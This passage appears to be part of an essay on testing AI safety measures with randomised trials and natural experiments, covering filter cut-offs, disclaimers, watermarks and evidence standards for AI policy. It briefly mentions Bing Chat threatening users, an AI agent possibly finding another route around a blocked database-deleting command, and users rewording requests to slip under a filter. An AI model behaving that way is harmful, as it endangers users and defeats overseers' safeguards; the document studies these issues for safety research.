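| Risk without the measure | People per group to detect a halving | People per group to detect a cut of one tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 148,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 149 million |

No university could recruit 9.4 million people, but a large company already has that many users. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, so the trial would need about 6% of them. But the company can't see most harms. If someone takes the wrong dose of a drug, its records contain only a conversation. The company would have to link those records to hospital data, with users' permission.

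A staged rollout could provide the comparison group. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to practices such as staged deployment. If a company chose at random which users got a new safety measure first, it could compare them with the users still waiting. Starting with paying customers or a single country would bias the comparison, because those users may differ from the rest. The rollout also has to be slow. In a one-month rollout, only a twelfth of the year's harms would occur, so the trial would need about 56 million people per group.

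When harms are too rare even for that, researchers need a proxy. Suppose a thousand people take some risky step that the company can record for each person harmed. A trial that counted those steps would need only 4,700 people per group. But a measure that reduces the risky step may not reduce the harm, just as the prison visits improved teenagers' attitudes without reducing crime. A company that runs a trial with millions of people should therefore also record several possible proxies, so that later trials can safely use the best one.

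Ordinary safety tests can still rule out common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues this by comparing them with early drug trials. According to the paper, regulators once treated a small trial with no observed side effects as evidence that a drug was safe. Failures such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led to the modern requirement for larger trials with plans registered in advance, but nobody concluded that trials were useless. A model that gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing a test of 520 prompts. Developers can therefore use benchmarks for common failures and save large trials for rare ones.

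### Answers that researchers can't hand out

No ethics committee would approve a trial that randomly gave instructions to some would-be poisoners and not others. Researchers can instead use a harmless task that requires the same skills, as in the Boston laboratory trial, or a natural experiment, such as the one Kireyev found in models' inconsistency.

Safety filters may offer another natural experiment. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 1 and blocks those that score 0.70 or higher. A request that scores 0.71 is hardly different from one that scores 0.69, but only the second gets an answer. Researchers could compare what users just above and just below the cut-off do next, a method economists call regression discontinuity. Since the company already answers requests just below the cut-off, nobody would get a dangerous answer for the sake of research.

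The comparison would apply only to borderline requests, so it couldn't measure how refusals affect someone who openly asks how to build a bomb. It would also fail if people reworded their requests until they fell below the cut-off, because the answered group would then contain the most determined users. Using only each user's first request would largely avoid this problem.

### Records that only companies have

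Outsiders can't run such an analysis without the company's data. Bengio and colleagues report that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. Researchers often have to rely on what users volunteer. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of psychological harm from chatbots, had to use cases that people reported themselves, through channels that reached a limited part of the public. Such cases can show how a conversation went wrong, but researchers can't calculate a rate of harm without knowing how many similar conversations went well.

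The paper recommends that companies share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. It also recommends including borderline cases, which might reveal early warning signs. To evaluate a safety measure, researchers would also need to know who had received it and how many people used the product without trouble. A company worried about privacy could run the researchers' analysis on its own computers and share only the totals.

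EU law will soon let researchers request such data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits, and researchers vetted by the authorities will be able to request data to judge whether the company's measures against systemic risks are adequate.

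How much this will help is uncertain. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, but most people mainly use ChatGPT to chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but this is unsettled. Researchers with access to the data also couldn't assign users to groups, so they would have to look for natural experiments in the records, such as an update that reached some users late.

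Audits are better suited to claims about how a measure is built, such as Anthropic's claim that its watermark doesn't identify users.

Researchers can sometimes run an experiment on the platform itself. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered a plan to test labels on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, with 1,000 users in five groups. One group sees human-written answers and another sees AI-written answers, both without labels. The other three see AI content with a label that reads only "AI-generated", one that says a person revised the text, or one that points to references. The outcomes include clicks, likes and comments from the platform's records, as well as credibility ratings.

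The plan shows that a field test of labels can be simple, but it has weaknesses. The clearest comparison is between AI answers with the plain label and AI answers without one. The other two labels appear on answers that someone has revised or added sources to, so any effect might come from the changed content. Deng and Qian also expect to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with 200 people per group. By the usual formula, if each person gives one rating, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28, and the same chance of detecting 0.2 would take about 390 people per group. The trial also doesn't compare true answers with false ones, so it can show whether labels put readers off but not whether they protect readers from falsehoods.

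### Reasons not to find out

A company that has the data to test a safety measure may prefer not to. For example, a developer might show a disclaimer because a law requires it or its lawyers advise it. The disclaimer serves that purpose whether or not it makes users more careful. If a trial finds no benefit, the developer has to remove a visible safety measure, keep one that it knows doesn't work, or pay for something better. It can avoid that choice by not running the trial. A manager could skip the trial in good faith, simply because there are other things to spend the money on.

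The law can also discourage testing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. An engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible flaw may become evidence against the employer, and so may a null result from a safety trial.

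Companies also choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, according to Casper and colleagues. Some companies publish unwelcome results, as Amazon did when its trial found that an unreleased model improved plans for radiological attacks. But outsiders can't know how many results companies have kept private, so the published ones may be more favorable than the rest.

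University researchers also have ties to the industry. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a handful of prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Many also depend on the companies for data and computing power, and may be reluctant to risk the companies' goodwill by running a trial that could embarrass a partner. These ties don't show that the researchers' findings are wrong.

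Public registration would make it harder to hide a null result, because everyone would know the trial had taken place. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* goes further and asks companies to commit to publishing their safety experiments whatever the outcome. Casper and colleagues want developers to be required to document risks, and courts to be able to compare different developers' documents. A company that had never looked for a problem might then appear worse than one that had looked and found it.

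Lawmakers could also reward testing by letting a company change the wording of a legally required notice if a registered trial found that the new wording worked at least as well. Companies that dislike the official notice would then have a reason to test it.

### Models that change faster than trials

The Boston trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and newer models had appeared by the time its results came out. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses this and related problems. If a company updates a model during a trial, people who join early receive a different treatment from people who join late. People in the group without AI may use it anyway, and people in the same workplace may pass on what they learn. The paper cites interviews with 16 practitioners who had run such trials and reported similar difficulties.

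One of its solutions is to "pin" the model, keeping the same version for the whole trial. This makes the result easier to interpret, but that version may no longer be in use when the trial ends. The paper also proposes a stricter standard for new causal claims, with a 0.5% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. That would protect against flukes, but in the rare-harm example it would raise the number of people needed per group from 4.7 million to about 8 million, making trials even slower.

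For low-risk measures, a company could keep a trial running as it updates the model. For instance, it could leave a random 1% of users without a general disclaimer and compare them with everyone else after each update. The results for a single version might be imprecise, but researchers could combine them across versions and see whether the effect was growing or shrinking. Withholding crisis-line referrals in this way wouldn't be acceptable.

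An estimate of uplift depends heavily on what the model knows, so it may be out of date within months. A trial of whether people notice a warning, such as a small grey banner, should stay relevant for longer because its result depends mostly on people, who change more slowly. This makes trials of warnings more valuable in the long term than their modest subject suggests.

Much of the delay comes before a trial starts. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to join their study of attack planning. More than 2,000 signed up, and the team vetted all of them by hand. A government institute could keep a pool of vetted volunteers ready for the next model and start a new trial when benchmark scores suddenly jump. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using benchmarks as this kind of early warning, alongside large, registered studies of people.

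### The parachute argument

People may also see no need for a trial when a measure seems obviously useful. The standard joke about this is a 2003 paper in the medical journal *BMJ*, in which Smith and Pell reported that nobody had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes. According to Scientific American, they invited the keenest advocates of evidence-based medicine to take part in a "double blind, randomised, placebo controlled, crossover trial of the parachute", in which each participant would jump once with a parachute and once without.

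For *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018), researchers approached 92 aircraft passengers, and 23 agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, chosen at random. The aircraft were parked on the ground, and the average jump was 0.6 metres. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury.

As the trial shows, when people are convinced that a measure works, the only ones willing to go without it may be those who don't need it. A trial of refusals could find no benefit for the same reason if it used only silly requests, and so could a trial of crisis referrals if it excluded everyone in serious danger. Safe stand-in tasks solve an ethical problem, but the safer the task, the less we can learn about dangerous cases from a null result.

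Doctors have used the parachute joke to argue that some treatments need no trial, usually without good reason. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* (Powell, Olivier and Prasad, 2022) describes an analysis, which Prasad co-wrote, of 35 articles that compared a medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had begun or completed randomised trials of 22 of the practices, and only six had clearly shown a benefit, though some trials were unfinished. Where the analysts could calculate the benefit, the practices reduced risk by between 11 and 31 percentage points, whereas a parachute reduces the risk of death by more than 99 percentage points.

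Established treatments fail trials fairly often. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* identified 396 "medical reversals", in which a trial contradicted a practice that doctors already used. These cases show that doctors' confidence in a treatment can't replace a trial. The number isn't an estimate of what share of medicine is wrong, because the reviewers had to judge which practices counted as established, and editors may prefer to publish surprising results.

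A parachute needs no trial because it turns almost certain death into almost certain survival, and the result is visible within minutes. Most AI safety measures meet none of these conditions. The harm is rare even without the measure, the benefit depends on what a user or reviewer decides to do, and the measure could backfire. The closest equivalent to a parachute may be a filter that stops an AI agent from running a command that would delete a database. A blocked command can't delete anything, although the agent might find another way to do it.

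Powell and colleagues propose a trial design for treatments that might be "parachutes", so effective that they don't need to be compared with the standard treatment. Their example is a cancer drug that appeared to clear the tumours in all of the first 12 patients. Patients would be randomly assigned one of three similar new drugs, and none would get the standard surgery, chemotherapy and radiotherapy. If relapses on all three drugs exceeded a limit set in advance, the researchers would start comparing the best of the three with the standard treatment.

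An employer could test human review in the same way. If it believes that its reviewers catch nearly every error, it could plant some known errors among their cases, ensuring that no decision on a planted case takes effect. It carries on if the reviewers miss no more than, say, 10% of the planted errors, and otherwise starts a randomised comparison between the current process and a different one. The employer has to decide beforehand what result would change its mind, a step people often skip.

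### How much proof should a measure need?

Governments have to decide what to do before trials produce results, and researchers disagree about how much evidence they need. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Bommasani and 16 colleagues, argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy and that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policies. It also called for research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people can already do. This position is attractive because a demanding rule aimed at the wrong risk costs a lot and may prevent useful work.

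Casper and colleagues answer that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and reveal it selectively, so a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get it. Existing evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded, and this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

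Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. Both they and Hiscott quote S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco and later broke with the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't list. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The criticism of the disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

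The two sides disagree less than they appear to. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 article called for incident reporting and monitoring but didn't say what regulators should do about them. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone *substantive* regulation, which restricts what developers may do with their systems. But they argue that it is also a reason to adopt *process* regulation, which governs how developers work, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Food law does both, banning some ingredients and requiring nutrition labels. Process rules usually cost less, and they produce the information lawmakers need to judge stricter rules.

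Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this kind. Most would clearly produce evidence, but the case is less clear for labelling AI-made content with watermarks, metadata and visible notices. A hidden watermark can help researchers count AI-made content, but a visible label can make people doubt true claims. A visible label can do this harm even if it is called a process rule, so requiring one needs more evidence than requiring a company to file a report.

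Much of this dispute is about whether a harm is certain enough to justify acting, which is a separate question from whether a particular measure reduces that harm. Tobacco companies demanded proof that smoking was dangerous. Someone who asks whether warnings on cigarette packets work isn't disputing the danger, and the warnings can stay in place while they find out.

A sensible standard of evidence would depend on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can undo it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure has a 30% chance of working and would prevent 20 units of harm a year if it did. Its expected benefit is 6 units a year. The measure is worth adopting without any test if its drawbacks amount to 1 unit a year, but not if they amount to 10, because they would then exceed the benefit by 4 units a year on average, or 40 over ten years.

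Now suppose a government adopts the expensive measure for one year, tests it, and keeps it only if it works. It loses 4 units on average in the first year. It then has a 30% chance of gaining 10 units a year for nine years, which is worth 27 units on average. The overall expected gain is 23 units, so the measure is worth trying even though it probably doesn't work.

The calculation assumes that someone runs the test and acts on the result. A measure that a government could withdraw but never examines is effectively permanent. A government may also test a measure and not act on the result, as when California kept its prison visits after a disappointing trial. A law could address this by expiring on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it after seeing an evaluation.

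The cost should also include any harm the measure does to users, such as distress from reminders that a chatbot isn't human.

### Testing refusals, disclaimers and watermarks

A trial of refusals could measure uplift and displacement together. Volunteers with basic programming skills would try to break into a practice computer on a closed network, with a bonus for success. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would have a leading model that answered all their questions. The second would have the same model, but it would refuse to help with the attack. These two groups could also use any other AI tool they could find. The third would have only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

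The outcome is the share of each group that breaks in. Suppose it is 40% with answers, 36% with refusals and 20% without AI. The model's help would then raise the share by 20 percentage points, and refusals would remove only 4 of those points, so displacement would be 80%. With about 380 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 10 points or more if refusals made no difference.

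If the trial ruled out an effect that large, a developer would have good reason to relax the refusals that most obstruct security staff, and to put more effort into agreeing on common rules with its competitors. If the second group did little better than the third, the refusals would be worth keeping despite the inconvenience. Paid volunteers have a reason to persist, though, so the trial would miss people who give up on a bad idea at the first obstacle. The comparison of requests just above and below a filter's cut-off could help provide evidence about those people.

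A chatbot company could test disclaimers by randomly assigning users to see no notice, a permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, or a specific warning that appears only on the kinds of question it often gets wrong. The trial should last at least three months, so that people have time to start ignoring the notice. It should cover subjects where mistakes do little damage, such as cooking and travel. The company would check a random sample of answers, ask the users who received them the next day what they had done with them, and then correct any mistakes. It should ask each person only once, because being asked might make them more careful.

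The main outcome is the share of wrong answers that people act on, and the company should also count the right answers they reject. To detect a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of wrong answers acted on, the company would need about 385 replies about wrong answers in each group. If 5% of answers are wrong and 40% of users reply, it would have to check roughly 19,000 answers per group. An AI system could check the answers first, with people confirming the errors it finds.

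If the permanent notice did no better than no notice, and the confidence interval excluded a useful benefit, the company should stop counting the notice as a safety measure, even if its lawyers want to keep it. If the specific warning reduced mistakes without making people reject many more correct answers, it should become the standard.

A university could test whether watermarks deter cheating. It would tell all students that staff check essays with an ordinary AI detector. In half of the classes, chosen at random, it would also tell them that staff check for watermarks, and staff would do so. Assigning whole classes is better than assigning individual students because classmates talk to each other. The university would need access to AI developers' watermark detectors, which few institutions have.

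The outcome is the share of essays that AI mostly wrote, which the university would estimate in both groups with the same detector, one that doesn't rely on watermarks. That would also catch students who had switched to an unmarked model. Some students might disguise AI writing well enough to fool both this detector and the watermark detector, so the university should compare coursework with essays written under supervision. Students in the same class tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent volunteer. With a typical allowance for this (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the university would need about 24 classes of 30 students in each group to detect a fall in the share from 30% to 20%.

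If AI-written essays became clearly less common in the classes that knew about the watermark checks, developers would have a strong reason to give more schools access to their detectors. If a trial of that size found no difference, schools that already use a good detector would have little reason to add watermark checks as a deterrent.
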